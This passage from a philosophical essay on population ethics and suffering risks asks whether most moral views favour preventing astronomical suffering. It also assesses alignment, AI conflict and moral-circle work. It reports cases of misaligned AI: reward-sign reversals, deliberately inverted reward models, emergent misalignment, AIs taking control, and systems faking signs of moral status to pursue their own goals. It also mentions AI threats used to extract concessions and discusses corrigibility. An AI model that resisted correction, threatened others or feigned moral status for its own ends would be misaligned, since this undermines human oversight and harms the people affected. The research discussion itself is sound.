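| Person-affecting views with the asymmetry | Benefits to people; creating miserable lives is bad, creating happy ones is neutral | Yes |
| Person-affecting views without it | Benefits to people who exist either way | No, it makes no difference |
| Rights and duties | Respect for rights, help for those in need | Yes if someone would wrong these beings; otherwise it depends on a duty to help |
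| Perfectionism | More excellence and achievement | Usually, if misery counts too |
| Retributive views | People getting what they deserve | Yes for everyone who does not deserve to suffer |

### Views that add up welfare

For a total utilitarian, the ten billion lives, at −50 each, have a total value of −500 billion, so preventing them is a gain of 500 billion. A critical-level view subtracts the critical level from each life's welfare. With a level of +10, each life counts as −60, and the gain rises to 600 billion. With a level of −60, each life would count as +10, and prevention would be a loss. But Chappell and colleagues note that theorists generally set the level at zero or above, because a negative level gives positive value to some lives that are not worth living.

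Critical-range views replace the single level with a range. If the range runs from 0 to +20, adding a life at −50 makes the world worse, while adding one at +10 makes it neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. Some versions extend the range below zero. With a range from −10 to +10, adding a life at −50 still makes the world worse, but adding one at −5 does not, so on this kind of view even an astronomical number of slightly miserable lives would not make the world worse.

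Prioritarians think that a given benefit matters more if it goes to someone badly off. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-additive axiologies in large worlds*, represent this with a function that always rises with welfare, but more slowly, or at least no faster, the better off someone already is. One such function is *f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*/50), where *x* is a life's welfare. A life at +50 then counts for 0.63 and a life at −50 for −1.72, so preventing one miserable life is worth as much as creating about 2.7 happy ones.

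Strict negative utilitarians count only suffering, so they want astronomical suffering prevented. Some related views go much further. Knutsson (2024), in an essay on the state of population ethics, praises a theory by Clark Wolf that ranks outcomes by how much misery they contain and uses other principles only to break ties. Knutsson also quotes the philosopher Christoph Fehige, who compares a person with every preference satisfied to a barrel full to the brim. An unsatisfied preference is like a glass of water taken out of the barrel, and nothing can raise the water above the brim. On this view no world is better than an empty one, and even a very happy life with one small frustration is slightly worse than no life. Someone can reject all these views and still want the ten billion lives at −50 prevented.

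### The average view

Average utilitarians can disagree with the premise outright. Suppose that everyone else in the test case, another ten billion people, has a life at −100. If the second group comes into existence at −50, the average is

(10 billion × −100 + 10 billion × −50) / 20 billion = −75.

Preventing the second group lowers the average from −75 to −100. On the average view this makes the world worse, although the only effect is that ten billion miserable beings never exist. In a starker case from Chappell and colleagues, it also counts as an improvement to add a million people to a world with one person in excruciating pain, if each of them suffers very slightly less.

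Adding *n* lives at welfare *x* to a population of *N* with average *b* changes the average by *n*(*x* − *b*)/(*N* + *n*). The sign depends only on whether *x* is above or below *b*, so average utilitarians oppose prevention only when the victims would be better off than everyone else is on average. Whether that could happen in the real world depends on whom one counts. Tarsney and Thomas point out that at any one time in recent history, Earth has been home to billions of mammals, trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals. They prove that when the population unaffected by our choices is large enough, the average view gives the same verdicts as a critical-level view whose level is that population's average. If wild animals count fully and their lives average −60, an average utilitarian should welcome ten billion people at −50. If animals' lives average +5, an average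 utilitarian should want to prevent those people's existence slightly more strongly than a total utilitarian would.

The average view is also insensitive to scale in some cases. If nobody else ever lived, ten billion lives at −50 and 10^25 lives at −50 would be equally bad, because the average is the same.

Variable-value views multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises steeply at first and then levels off, so they resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. Take the function *N*/(*N* + 1 billion). If a million people live at −100, adding a million at −50 makes the world worse, as it does on the total view. With ten billion in each group, the addition raises the world's value from about −91 to −71. For this function and these welfare levels, the addition starts to count as an improvement once each group exceeds a billion people,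 so the view fails the test at the scale that matters for s-risks.

The average view has had a few prominent defenders, including Garrett Hardin and John Harsanyi, but most philosophers reject it. Ordinary people are more ambivalent. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 245 Americans to compare a civilisation of 1,000 people at a happiness level of −100 with one that added another 1,000 who were less unhappy. On average, participants preferred the larger civilisation, even when the extra people were at −90. Yet when asked in general terms about creating unhappy people who are less unhappy than average, the same participants tended to call it bad. They seem to have compared averages without noticing that this meant treating the addition of unhappy people as an improvement.

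### People who would otherwise never exist

Person-affecting views start from the thought that morality is about making people happy, not about making happy people. In its simplest form the reasoning has three steps:

1. One outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone.
2. An outcome can be worse for someone only if that person exists in both outcomes.
3. The ten billion exist in only one of the two outcomes, so their misery cannot make it the worse one.

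Under what Greaves calls the Neutrality Principle, adding a person without affecting anyone else's welfare makes the world neither better nor worse. The principle applies to miserable people as much as to happy ones, so it implies that preventing miserable people from existing is no improvement.

This exception covers far more than the average view's. Who will be alive in a million years depends on countless earlier events, including any effort to prevent an s-risk. *Repugnance and replacement* calls a person "necessary" if they exist in every outcome under consideration, and the distant future contains practically no such people. Unless it is amended, a person-affecting view gives reason to prevent an s-risk only for the sake of the few victims who would exist whatever happened, such as people alive today who might live to see it.

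Most person-affecting theorists amend their view by accepting the asymmetry, on which creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is neutral. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics* (2014), many philosophers who deny that an extra happy life improves the world still think that an utterly miserable one makes it worse.

The asymmetry is hard to justify. One could change the first step so that an outcome can also be worse because it is *bad for* someone, without comparison to non-existence. But then it seems an outcome should also be better when it is good for someone, and the view loses what made it distinctive. Another proposal changes the second step so that a person can be worse off for having been created, but never better off. Caviola and colleagues cite work by Jacob Nebel which suggests that this is easier to defend than it looks.

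The simple asymmetry also implausibly ranks an empty world above one where nearly everyone has an excellent life and a few people have a rare disease that makes life not worth living. It does so because it gives the happy lives no weight to offset the miserable ones. Chappell and colleagues consider this a strong objection, but it concerns the value of happy lives, and both sides of that dispute want the ten billion miserable lives prevented. Someone who accepts the strict asymmetry may not mind the absence of future generations and still think it critically important to avert a dystopia. However, DiGiovanni notes that the asymmetry alone does not put reducing suffering ahead of making existing people happier.

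### Rights, duties and the ethics of risk

Theories of rights and duties are mainly about what people may and must do. Greaves argues that they still need a ranking of outcomes, because although they limit how people may pursue the good, it is implausible that the good has no role. A few philosophers, such as John Taurek and Philippa Foot, disagree. In the test case, these limits don't rule out prevention, because it is assumed to wrong nobody, but many real methods of prevention would wrong someone.

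How strongly a rights theory supports prevention depends on the cause of the suffering. If the ten billion are digital workers whom their owners will exploit, preventing their existence prevents ten billion violations. If they are wild animals on another planet, nobody violates their rights, so the theory supports prevention only if it also includes a duty to help. It isn't obvious that we can owe such a duty to beings who will never exist if we succeed. Gloor's idea of minimal morality, which DiGiovanni's guide mentions, avoids this difficulty. It includes a responsibility to avoid foreseeable risks of extremely bad outcomes for others, which one can accept without deciding how good or bad different populations are.

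Knutsson's 2025 analysis also avoids ranking populations and does not assume any one moral theory. It starts from judgements about who may expose whom to danger. An old hermit with no family may go swimming despite the chance of drowning, because nobody else bears the risk. Risking a stranger's life to make oneself a fortune is much worse, because the possible harm is great, the stranger has not agreed, and only the person who decides stands to profit. Some writers on risk infer that everyone has a right not to be put in danger, though strong enough reasons can override it. Knutsson finds this reasonable but relies on weaker claims, that imposing a risk always needs a justification and that greater gains to others are not enough to justify imposing a risk of extreme suffering on someone without consent.

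Like the stranger, the possible victims of space colonisation cannot consent, while others would gain. By contrast, Knutsson argues, preventing s-risks does not usually involve creating new beings or endangering anyone for someone else's pleasure. The main objection Knutsson expects is that the same effort could help people who are suffering now, and that an empathetic person might feel bound to respond to them first. Knutsson does not accept this as a reason against focusing strongly on s-risks, but also wants significant resources to go towards present suffering.

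This gives people another reason to accept the premise without adding up welfare. It works best for suffering that someone's choices would cause. Nobody imposes a natural s-risk on its victims, so the case for preventing one has to rest instead on the judgement that severe suffering matters a great deal whatever its cause. Knutsson also accepts this judgement and doubts that positive welfare exists, but most of the argument about risk should appeal to people who do not share that doubt.

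### Achievement and desert

Perfectionists value excellence and achievement for their own sake. Caviola and colleagues give the example of Vincent van Gogh, whose life may have contained more suffering than happiness but may still have been worth living because of what he achieved. Suppose that each of the ten billion lives contains 50 units of misery but also achievements worth 70. A perfectionist who counts both gives each life a value of +20 and would regret preventing it. This is a real exception, but it applies only when achievements outweigh misery, and the victims in most s-risk scenarios achieve nothing comparable. A perfectionist who counts *only* achievement would be indifferent to any number of tormented lives that achieved nothing, though few people hold so narrow a view.

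More troublingly, the suffering could serve someone else's achievement, as when miserable digital workers build a magnificent civilisation. The test case excludes this by holding everything else fixed, but an actual s-risk might involve it. Knutsson compares accepting such suffering to accepting the misery and death of unwilling innocents for national glory, and doubts that it is any better when the glory belongs to all of civilisation.

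On retributive views, wrongdoers' suffering can be good. Greaves sets this aside by comparing only outcomes in which people get what they deserve to the same extent. Without that assumption, the verdict depends on who the ten billion are. If one in ten deserves a life at −50, nine billion do not, and a retributivist should want their misery prevented. Animals and digital workers have generally done nothing to deserve punishment. Most retributivists also think punishment should be proportionate to the crime, which rules out unlimited suffering, though believers in eternal damnation may disagree. A retributivist can also want wrongdoers to suffer without being committed to creating more of them.

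Retributive views may matter more as a cause of s-risks than as an exception to the premise. DiGiovanni lists retributive agents who gain control of powerful technology as one possible source of deliberate suffering on an astronomical scale. Their victims might be innocent by nearly everyone else's standards.

### Do the exceptions refute the premise?

If defenders of the premise dismiss a view as implausible only because it tolerates miserable lives, they make the premise true by definition. But the two main exceptions have other problems. Average utilitarians must prefer a world with one extremely happy person to a world with ten billion people who are each very slightly less happy. A person-affecting view without the asymmetry implies that creating ten billion people with wonderful lives is no better than creating ten billion different people with mediocre ones.

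Still, as Arrhenius proved, every population axiology has unwelcome implications. (Knutsson replies in a 2024 essay that most of Arrhenius's theorems do not threaten anyone who denies that extra happiness for some can make up for misery in others.) One bad result is therefore not enough to reject a theory, and people have to decide which principles they would give up last. Surely one of the last, for most people, would be the principle that adding miserable lives, with no other effects, makes the world worse. They are more confident of it than of any general theory about averages or possible people, so the exceptions count mainly against the views that produce them. The exceptions are also why the premise has to say "nearly". It is a claim about the views that people find credible, and one can easily state a view that contradicts it.

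Of the two exceptions, the average view poses the greater problem. A person-affecting theorist who is indifferent to the ten billion lives has no reason to oppose preventing them if nothing is sacrificed to do so. Prevention is as good as doing nothing on that view and better on most others. An average utilitarian may oppose prevention, so it is not strictly sign-robust for anyone who takes the average view seriously. This opposition may matter little at a large scale, however. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that if one weights each theory's evaluation by the probability that the theory is true, the total and critical-level views increasingly determine the outcome as the number of lives grows, even for someone who thinks those views unlikely.

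### What people think about very large populations

If the premise is a claim about what people find credible, experiments by Caviola and colleagues help assess it. In the most relevant one, 789 Americans imagined two civilisations that would last for millions of years and differ only in size. One group imagined that everyone in both civilisations was happy, and the other that everyone was unhappy. Participants made three comparisons, each between a population and one ten times as large. The researchers told them to assume several Earth-like planets, plenty of resources and no overpopulation. Both groups then made the same comparisons for people whose lives were exactly neutral.

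The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), with 4 for no preference.

| Everyone is | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but this preference weakened as the numbers grew and eventually reversed, with a slight preference for one billion happy people over ten billion. Their aversion to larger unhappy populations strengthened as the numbers grew. The researchers call this pattern asymmetric scope sensitivity. When asked for an ideal size, the median participant chose 1.5 million for the happy civilisation and 100, rather than zero, for the unhappy one. The researchers suggest that some people may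 want humanity to continue even if everyone is miserable.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, Magnus Vinding argues that people seem to think it more valuable to prevent a vast unhappy population than to create a vast happy one, if they care less and less about making a happy population larger but more and more about keeping an unhappy one small. He expects the difference to persist, and perhaps to grow, for populations of trillions or more. Governments that represented their citizens' views would then put more effort into preventing the worst futures than into creating the largest happy ones. Vinding does not claim that this would be right just because it is democratic.

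Vinding reports that Thomas Hurka argued that each extra happy life adds less value than the one before, and that Hurka seems sympathetic to the idea that the badness of extra suffering diminishes less, or not at all. Derek Parfit wrote that "the badness of extra suffering never declines". He found it more plausible that extra pleasure has diminishing value, but eventually rejected this view because of its implications.

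Views that limit how much value happy lives can add, but not how much miserable lives can subtract, imply what Parfit called the absurd conclusion, that a good world can become bad just by getting larger. Suppose each miserable life subtracts one unit of value, while all the happy lives together can never add more than a trillion. A world with a billion happy people and one miserable person is very good. Now multiply both groups by ten trillion. The happy lives add at most a trillion units and the miserable ones subtract ten trillion, so the world is terrible, although still only about one person in a billion is miserable. Anyone who holds such a view has an exceptionally strong reason to worry about astronomical suffering.

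The experiment supports the premise better than it supports Vinding's inference. At every size, people preferred fewer unhappy people to more. The evidence that their concern about suffering *grows* with scale is weaker, because ratings of larger neutral populations also fell, by 1.17 points between the first comparison and the last. Ratings of larger unhappy populations fell by only 0.72, though they had less room to fall because they began closer to the bottom of the scale. A general dislike of enormous populations could therefore explain much of both trends, and several participants mentioned overcrowding despite the instructions. It does not explain everything, since even in the largest comparison unhappiness moved the answer 1.16 points from the neutral rating, while happiness moved it only 0.23.

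Participants in this experiment never had to choose between preventing a miserable population and creating a happy one, and no population exceeded ten billion. Vinding acknowledges the limit on size and would like to see studies of much larger populations.

Surveys of how people weigh suffering against happiness have produced very different answers. When Caviola and colleagues asked what share of a world's people must be happy for it to be better than no world at all, participants said about 76% if the extremes were like falling in love and being tortured, and about 62% if the happiness and unhappiness were mild and equally intense. These answers imply that suffering counts roughly 3 and 1.6 times as much as happiness, far below the weight of about 100 at which Gloor estimated that a view becomes downside-focused. But in a pilot study that Vinding cites, 172 people considering whether to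 press a button to create a new world wanted about a hundred happy people for each unhappy one. In two further experiments, participants on average judged adding one extremely happy person to a world to be as good as adding one extremely unhappy person was bad.

The last result suggests that most people do not hold the asymmetry, but Stijn Bruers, who assessed the paper for the research-evaluation group Unjournal, has only weak confidence in that result. In the *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, he predicts that people's answers will depend on which other populations they could choose, and that they may favour the asymmetry when it helps them avoid conclusions they find repugnant. In the same evaluation, Reinstein calls the study a strong start that needs follow-up.

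Caviola and colleagues warn against drawing moral conclusions directly from such inconsistent judgements. Their own speculation differs from Vinding's. Participants moved somewhat closer to the total view when told to think carefully, so the researchers suggest that many people might, on reflection, regard a vast happy population as extremely desirable and a vast unhappy one as extremely undesirable.

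## Why the method of prevention matters

People who agree that a future without astronomical suffering would be better can still disagree about how to bring it about. In the test case of the ten billion miserable lives, acting required no sacrifice and affected nobody else. Real projects have side effects, and some projects would prevent suffering by preventing the future in which it would occur.

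Suppose that an action removes an expected amount *b* of suffering and changes expected happiness by *g*. For someone with suffering weight *w*, it is worth

*g* + *wb*.

If *b* is positive and *g* is zero or more, the action is good at every weight. If *b* is positive but *g* is negative, the action is good only by the standards of people whose *w* is above |*g*|/*b*, the happiness lost divided by the suffering removed. For example, if *g* = −5 and *b* = 0.1, the threshold is 5/0.1 = 50. A classical utilitarian, with *w* = 1, values this action at −5 + 0.1 = −4.9, and someone with *w* = 100 values it at −5 + 10 = +5.

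Like extinction prevention, worst-case work can therefore be good at some values of *w* and bad at others, but here the people who object are those with a low *w*. Very small losses of happiness hardly matter. If an action reduces happiness by 0.1 units and suffering by 1 unit, it does more good than harm whenever *w* is above 0.1, and almost nobody thinks suffering counts for as little as a tenth as much as happiness.

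An action can also backfire and raise expected suffering. Then *b* is negative, and people with a high *w* have the most reason to object. Someone who believes in rights may reject even an action that scores very well under the formula because it involves deceiving or coercing people, which the formula doesn't account for.

### Curing the problem or preventing the future

Gloor's 2018 analysis describes a future that is excellent in most respects, but in which part of the population suffers because of some problem X. Solving X would prevent the suffering, and so would preventing the whole future. Gloor thinks that virtually all value systems would welcome a well-targeted solution to X, but that only a few, which care mostly or exclusively about suffering, would welcome the loss of the whole future.

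Suppose this future contains 99 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering. A cure that removes the suffering and changes nothing else has *g* = 0 and *b* = 1, so it is worth *w*. Preventing this future entirely has *g* = −99 and *b* = 1, so it is worth *w* − 99.

| Suffering weight | Value of the cure | Value of preventing the future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −98 |
| 99 | 99 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 901 |

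Even at a weight of 1,000, the cure is better because the 99 units of happiness still have some value. Only a person who gives happiness no value would be indifferent between the two methods.

This agreement depends on the cure being reliable. If the cure works only half the time, it is worth 0.5*w*, and anyone whose *w* is above 198 should, by their own standards, prefer preventing the future to using the cure. That gives everyone else a reason to want a reliable cure.

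The main proposals for reducing s-risks differ in how closely they resemble the cure. The table gives a rough judgement of each, assuming for now that their effects are predictable.

| Proposal | Happiness | Suffering | Who might object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing space settlement | Large loss | Probably less | Upside-focused views |
| Aligning AI with human intent | Large gain | Unclear, probably less | Some suffering-focused views |
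| Avoiding conflict between AI systems | Gain | Probably less | Few views |
| Keeping malevolent people from power | Gain | Less | Rights-based views, if the method is unfair |
| Widening moral concern | Unclear | Probably less | Human-centred views and some suffering-focused ones |

### Opposing or slowing space settlement

Keeping everyone on Earth would prevent anyone from building a galaxy full of suffering workers or spreading wildlife to other planets, but it would also rule out a galaxy full of happy people. Gloor compares a perfect society that stays on Earth with an equally perfect one that spans many galaxies. On strongly downside-focused views, staying on Earth may be preferable in practice, because expansion brings new risks. On many upside-focused views, the smaller society would not be a very good outcome compared with the larger one.

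Opposing settlement might also fail to reduce suffering, since a crueller civilisation could take the space that humans left empty. And a campaign against settlement is likely to provoke a campaign for it. As DiGiovanni points out, if the two lobbies cancel each other out, both have wasted resources they could have spent on shared goals.

Delaying space settlement sacrifices far less of the future's value than preventing it. Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. This implies that a delay of one century loses at most about a ten-millionth of the future's value, or 0.00001 units if the future is worth 100 units of happiness. Suppose people use that century to work out how to settle space humanely, and this removes 0.001 units of expected suffering. The threshold weight is then 0.01, so even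 a classical utilitarian, who gives suffering and happiness equal weight, should favour the delay.

This changes if the delay might become permanent. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that it does, and that settlement would have produced 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. The expected loss of happiness rises to about 0.1, while the suffering removed only doubles, to 0.002, so the threshold rises from 0.01 to about 50.

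### Aligning AI with human intent

Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue what the people who build or use it intend. If alignment prevents a powerful AI from taking control of the future from humans, upside-focused views have an obvious reason to support it. Its effect on suffering is harder to judge. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) treats AI far more capable than humans as both a possible source of s-risks and a possible means of preventing them.

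Gloor's case for alignment begins with what such an AI would do if its goals had nothing to do with human values. It would probably settle space, because more resources help with almost any goal. Like the paperclip-making AI described earlier, it would be willing to create suffering minds for even a slight benefit, for example as robot workers or in detailed simulations of evolutionary history.

An aligned AI whose goals included concern for suffering would give up some efficiency to avoid causing it. Gloor suggests it might run fewer or less detailed simulations, or use robot designs that worked slightly less well but were happy most of the time. Digital minds may be impossible, but Gloor thinks even a 5% chance that they can suffer would matter a great deal, given how many there could be.

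Gloor concludes that alignment research is roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views if researchers pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they take great care to avoid them. DiGiovanni sees the same benefits and adds that solving alignment would give people a better chance to deliberate before they settle space. But DiGiovanni doubts that the work is robustly positive, because human values may be bad for digital minds, malevolent people could use an aligned AI, and attempts at alignment might almost succeed.

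The first problem would remain even if alignment worked perfectly. People with ordinary values built factory farms. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) list uncontrolled AI with flawed human values as a category of suffering risk separate from misuse and misalignment. They fear that such an AI would amplify present moral blind spots and lock them in. Gloor notes that an AI with human values might even create more neglected minds than an indifferent one would, because humans want sentient life to exist. It might simulate wild nature for its beauty, or fill virtual worlds with characters that can feel.

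An aligned AI is a powerful tool for whoever controls it. A sadistic dictator could do enormous harm with a system that carried out orders faithfully, but little with one that ignored them.

### Near misses

The third problem is what writers on s-risks call a near miss, in which an AI's goals are almost what its designers wanted. Such an AI may produce more suffering than one that is indifferent to humans. Suffering is irrelevant to most possible goals, such as making paperclips, so a system that pursues them will cause it only as a by-product. But if a system has learned in detail what makes minds happy or miserable, a small error could lead it to use that knowledge to make them miserable.

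In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives two examples of how an AI meant to promote human values could cause suffering. In the first, the AI has a perfect description of everything humans value, but a sign error makes it minimise those things instead of maximising them. The more accurate the description, the worse the result. Tomasik calls this a toy example and mentions safeguards, such as having independent teams each specify the goal. In the second, people ask for as many happy minds as possible, but the AI's definition of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it fills space with minds that suffer from depression, anxiety or other illnesses. This would involve far less suffering than the first case, because the AI would not be aiming for suffering.

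A low-stakes sign error of this kind occurred at OpenAI in 2019. According to *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), researchers were training an early language model to continue passages in a positive tone, and rewarded it for text human raters would like. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have led to gibberish, but the bug also reversed a penalty for straying from ordinary language, so the model kept writing natural sentences. Because the raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting raters stop a training run, as workers at Toyota can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.

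An instruction meant to keep out the worst text ended up defining the model's target. This shows that a simple mistake can produce the opposite of what designers want, but it is little evidence of how often that would happen in more advanced systems, which people would presumably test more carefully.

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, deliberately reversed the preferences of a reward model, a model that scores other models' answers during training. They trained it on 1,000 pairs of answers about medicine or finance, in which the harmful answer was marked as better. Before this, the model never preferred the harmful answer in their tests on practical advice. Afterwards it did so in 86–97% of cases across seven fields of advice outside its new training, while its score on a general benchmark fell by only about five points. The reversal was less thorough on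 eight broad, open-ended questions, where the model's preference for the harmful answer rose from 0.5% of cases to 17% after the medical training and 37% after the financial training.

Narrow training can affect ordinary language models in a similar way. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that models became broadly misaligned after training on insecure computer code, bad medical advice or even extreme sports. Researchers at OpenAI found an internal pattern of activity linked to this effect. They could make a model more aligned by suppressing the pattern and less aligned by amplifying it. However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the models had mastered their task, so stopping earlier could avoid it.

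Even a rare reversal could matter to someone who wants to minimise suffering, because suffering could increase far more than it could decrease. Tomasik supposes that the future will contain, by default, a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that successfully minimised suffering could remove only that millionth, while one whose goal was reversed could create nearly all the rest. On this crude calculation, giving an AI the goal of minimising suffering does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. Tomasik still suspects that it is quite good for people who can research such problems to care about suffering, but is less sure about writing that concern explicitly into an AI's goals.

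The value of alignment research as a whole depends heavily on how many attempts end in near misses. Suppose that an indifferent AI would cause 2 units of suffering, an aligned AI 1 unit, and a near miss 101 units, and that only the aligned AI would produce happiness, at 100 units. Research changes some futures that would have had an indifferent AI. Most of these get an aligned AI instead, but a small share become near misses. The table gives the average value of changing one such future.

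| Share that become near misses | *g* | *b* | Value | Research is bad when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5 | 0.5 | 99.5 + 0.5*w* | never |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 99 | never |
| 2% | 98 | −1 | 98 − *w* | *w* is above 98 |

A classical utilitarian supports the research in every row. For someone who cares only about suffering, the research goes from beneficial to harmful when the share of near misses passes 1%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

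The share probably also changes as research advances. Tomasik reasons that there would be almost no near misses without any alignment research, because nobody would have aimed AI at human values, and none with perfect research. The risk is highest somewhere in between, so more research could raise or lower it depending on where we are now.

Tomasik is also unsure whether near misses are worse overall than other outcomes. An AI that got human values slightly wrong might still avoid the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive, whereas an indifferent AI would simulate them if doing so were useful. The near-miss AI might also be so wrong about sentience that it created very few minds that could suffer.

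### Alignment with safeguards against the worst outcomes

Some approaches to alignment help protect against near misses. Gloor favours making AI systems corrigible, meaning that people can correct them or shut them down, since this leaves more time to notice a mistake. Another suggestion is to start with a limited AI that helps to stabilise the world and prevent arms races, and to put off trying to give an AI a full description of human values. Tomasik mentions the related principle of keeping an AI's design far from any that would maximise suffering, so that no single error could turn one into the other. These safeguards should appeal to people with almost any values, unless they delay useful AI so much that a great deal of happiness is lost.

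In a later essay, Gloor argues that whether alignment research in general raises or lowers s-risks matters less than one might think, because AI companies will try to align their systems even if altruists stop working on the problem. Altruists can therefore support alignment together with work aimed at preventing its worst failures, in a combination that reduces s-risks overall.

Another method is to influence what a misaligned AI would be like. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* covers how language models acquire traits such as sadism, spitefulness and punitiveness. If AI systems end up misaligned, the Center's researchers would rather they be indifferent than malicious, and cooperative than uncooperative. Hardly any view would object to this, because malice contributes nothing to anyone's happiness except perhaps the AI's own. But the researchers would also prefer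 that misaligned systems not settle space, and here the *g* + *wb* test can give a different result, because someone who expects misaligned AIs to create a great deal of happiness along with some suffering might prefer them to spread.

### Avoiding conflict between AI systems

Powerful AI systems with different goals might threaten each other, and some might carry out their threats. If one system cares about human welfare, a rival could try to extract concessions by threatening to create suffering. Carrying out the threat could be terrible by the first system's standards and a waste of resources by the second's.

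Researchers are therefore looking for ways to make such conflicts less likely or less destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk works on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. Baumann has developed one version, which gives an AI a surrogate goal. For example, the AI might be trained to care as much about stopping others from building some useless object as it does about preventing suffering. A rival would then have reason to threaten to build the object, and nobody would be hurt if it did. The AI would have to respond to these threats just as it would have responded to threats to cause suffering, or rivals would have no reason to accept the change.

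Other work deals with the causes of conflict. AI systems may fail to reach agreement because they have different ideas of fairness, or because they cannot trust what they learn about each other. DiGiovanni describes research on both problems and considers cooperation research arguably a more robust way to reduce s-risks than general alignment work. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposes identifying traits that make AI systems more likely to be involved in catastrophic conflict and testing current systems for them.

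War wastes resources, so peace should usually raise *g* as well as *b*. But two AI systems that avoid a war have more resources left, which they may use to create workers or simulations that suffer. For someone with a very high *w*, preventing conflict is good only if the suffering it averts exceeds the suffering those extra resources produce. This seems likely, though not certain, because whoever carries out a threat may cause suffering deliberately. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts in its *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* that many intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences, and is developing ways to check whether its own projects could make s-risks worse.

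### Keeping malevolent people from power

Sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, which psychologists call the "dark tetrad", tend to occur together, so people who enjoy cruelty may also be unusually manipulative and eager for power. Advanced technology might let such a person rule indefinitely. That tyranny would contain more suffering and probably much less happiness than the alternatives, so utilitarians have a reason to prevent it, however much weight they give to suffering.

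Keeping malevolent people out of power is hard to do fairly. According to the essay *What is malevolence*, they can be hard to recognise, partly because malevolence is a matter of degree and is compatible with having moral convictions. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidates for powerful jobs are dangerously malevolent, and that a screening test detects nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. The test would flag about 59 people, about 50 of them innocent. Excluding everyone it flags may be defensible for a few exceptionally powerful positions, but someone who values fairness and individual rights could reasonably object to using the test more widely.

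Rules that limit everyone's power avoid this problem. DiGiovanni suggests that AI companies strengthen their internal checks and balances and their security against hackers, so that no one person can gain unchecked control of an AI. More stable democracies might help too. These measures also offer some protection against rulers who are not sadistic but believe their enemies deserve to suffer.

### Widening moral concern

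If powerful people cared enough about every mind that can suffer, they would not knowingly allow an s-risk. Some altruists therefore try to extend moral concern to animals and digital minds. A review published by the Center for Reducing Suffering found that AI governance systematically left out animals' interests. When animals were mentioned, it was usually as resources for humans or as parts of an ecosystem. These altruists fear that AI will lock in this neglect.

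But greater concern can backfire. People who value the lives of animals or digital minds may want more of them to exist, and some of these lives may be miserable. Near misses could make this much worse. Tomasik notes that a cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so the computing power needed to simulate one person might be enough to simulate 28 cows. Someone who thinks a cow's suffering matters a tenth as much as a person's would consider 28 suffering cows as bad as 2.8 suffering people. If advocates with this view persuaded the world to fill space with happy cows, and an AI made the cows miserable by mistake, the result would be nearly three times as bad by their own standards as the same mistake with humans.

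*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes another danger of legal protections for AI systems. If the law protects every system that shows signs of deserving moral concern, systems that do not deserve it may acquire those signs to pursue their own goals. This could undermine the protections and leave the systems that do deserve concern more exposed to mistreatment.

People with human-centred values may object for different reasons. If they share Hendrycks's fear that utilitarians might trade humanity for blissful AIs, they may not want digital minds to have much moral weight.

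A norm against creating minds that will suffer severely does not encourage anyone to create more minds, and people can accept it without agreeing on how much a happy digital life is worth. DiGiovanni thinks norms against actions that risk immense suffering could be a robust way to help future generations. But DiGiovanni warns that advocacy for suffering-focused views could inspire reckless attempts to reduce suffering regardless of the consequences, and recommends promoting careful reflection that open-minded people of many outlooks would welcome.

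### The premise restated

The argument's first premise is about outcomes: nearly every moral view counts preventing astronomical suffering as an improvement when other things are equal. To support a shift of resources, it has to apply to actions as well, and for these other things are seldom equal. Most people give suffering at least as much weight as happiness, so they can accept an action that costs some happiness, provided that the loss is no larger than the suffering removed. With *w* at 1 or above, *g* + *wb* cannot then be negative. The premise survives in this form:

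*On nearly every moral view, it is good to make astronomical suffering less likely or less severe by methods that reduce expected suffering overall, cost no more happiness or other goods than the suffering they remove, and wrong nobody.*

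## Does being good on every view make something a priority?

The argument's third premise gives extra priority to options that are good on all credible views. Such an option is better than doing nothing, but it isn't necessarily better than one that is bad on some views and far better on others, because agreement that an option is good doesn't settle how good it is. Holding a door for someone with heavy boxes is good on nearly every moral view, but the benefit is too small to make it a funding priority for foundations.

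Suppose an altruist has 90% credence (degree of belief) in classical utilitarianism, with *w* = 1, and 10% in a suffering-focused view with a much higher *w*. The altruist can fund only one of two projects. The extinction project, from the earlier example with *G* = 100 and *B* = 1, lowers extinction risk by one percentage point and is worth 0.01(100 − *w*). The s-risk project removes 0.002 units of expected suffering and leaves happiness unchanged, so it is worth 0.002*w*.

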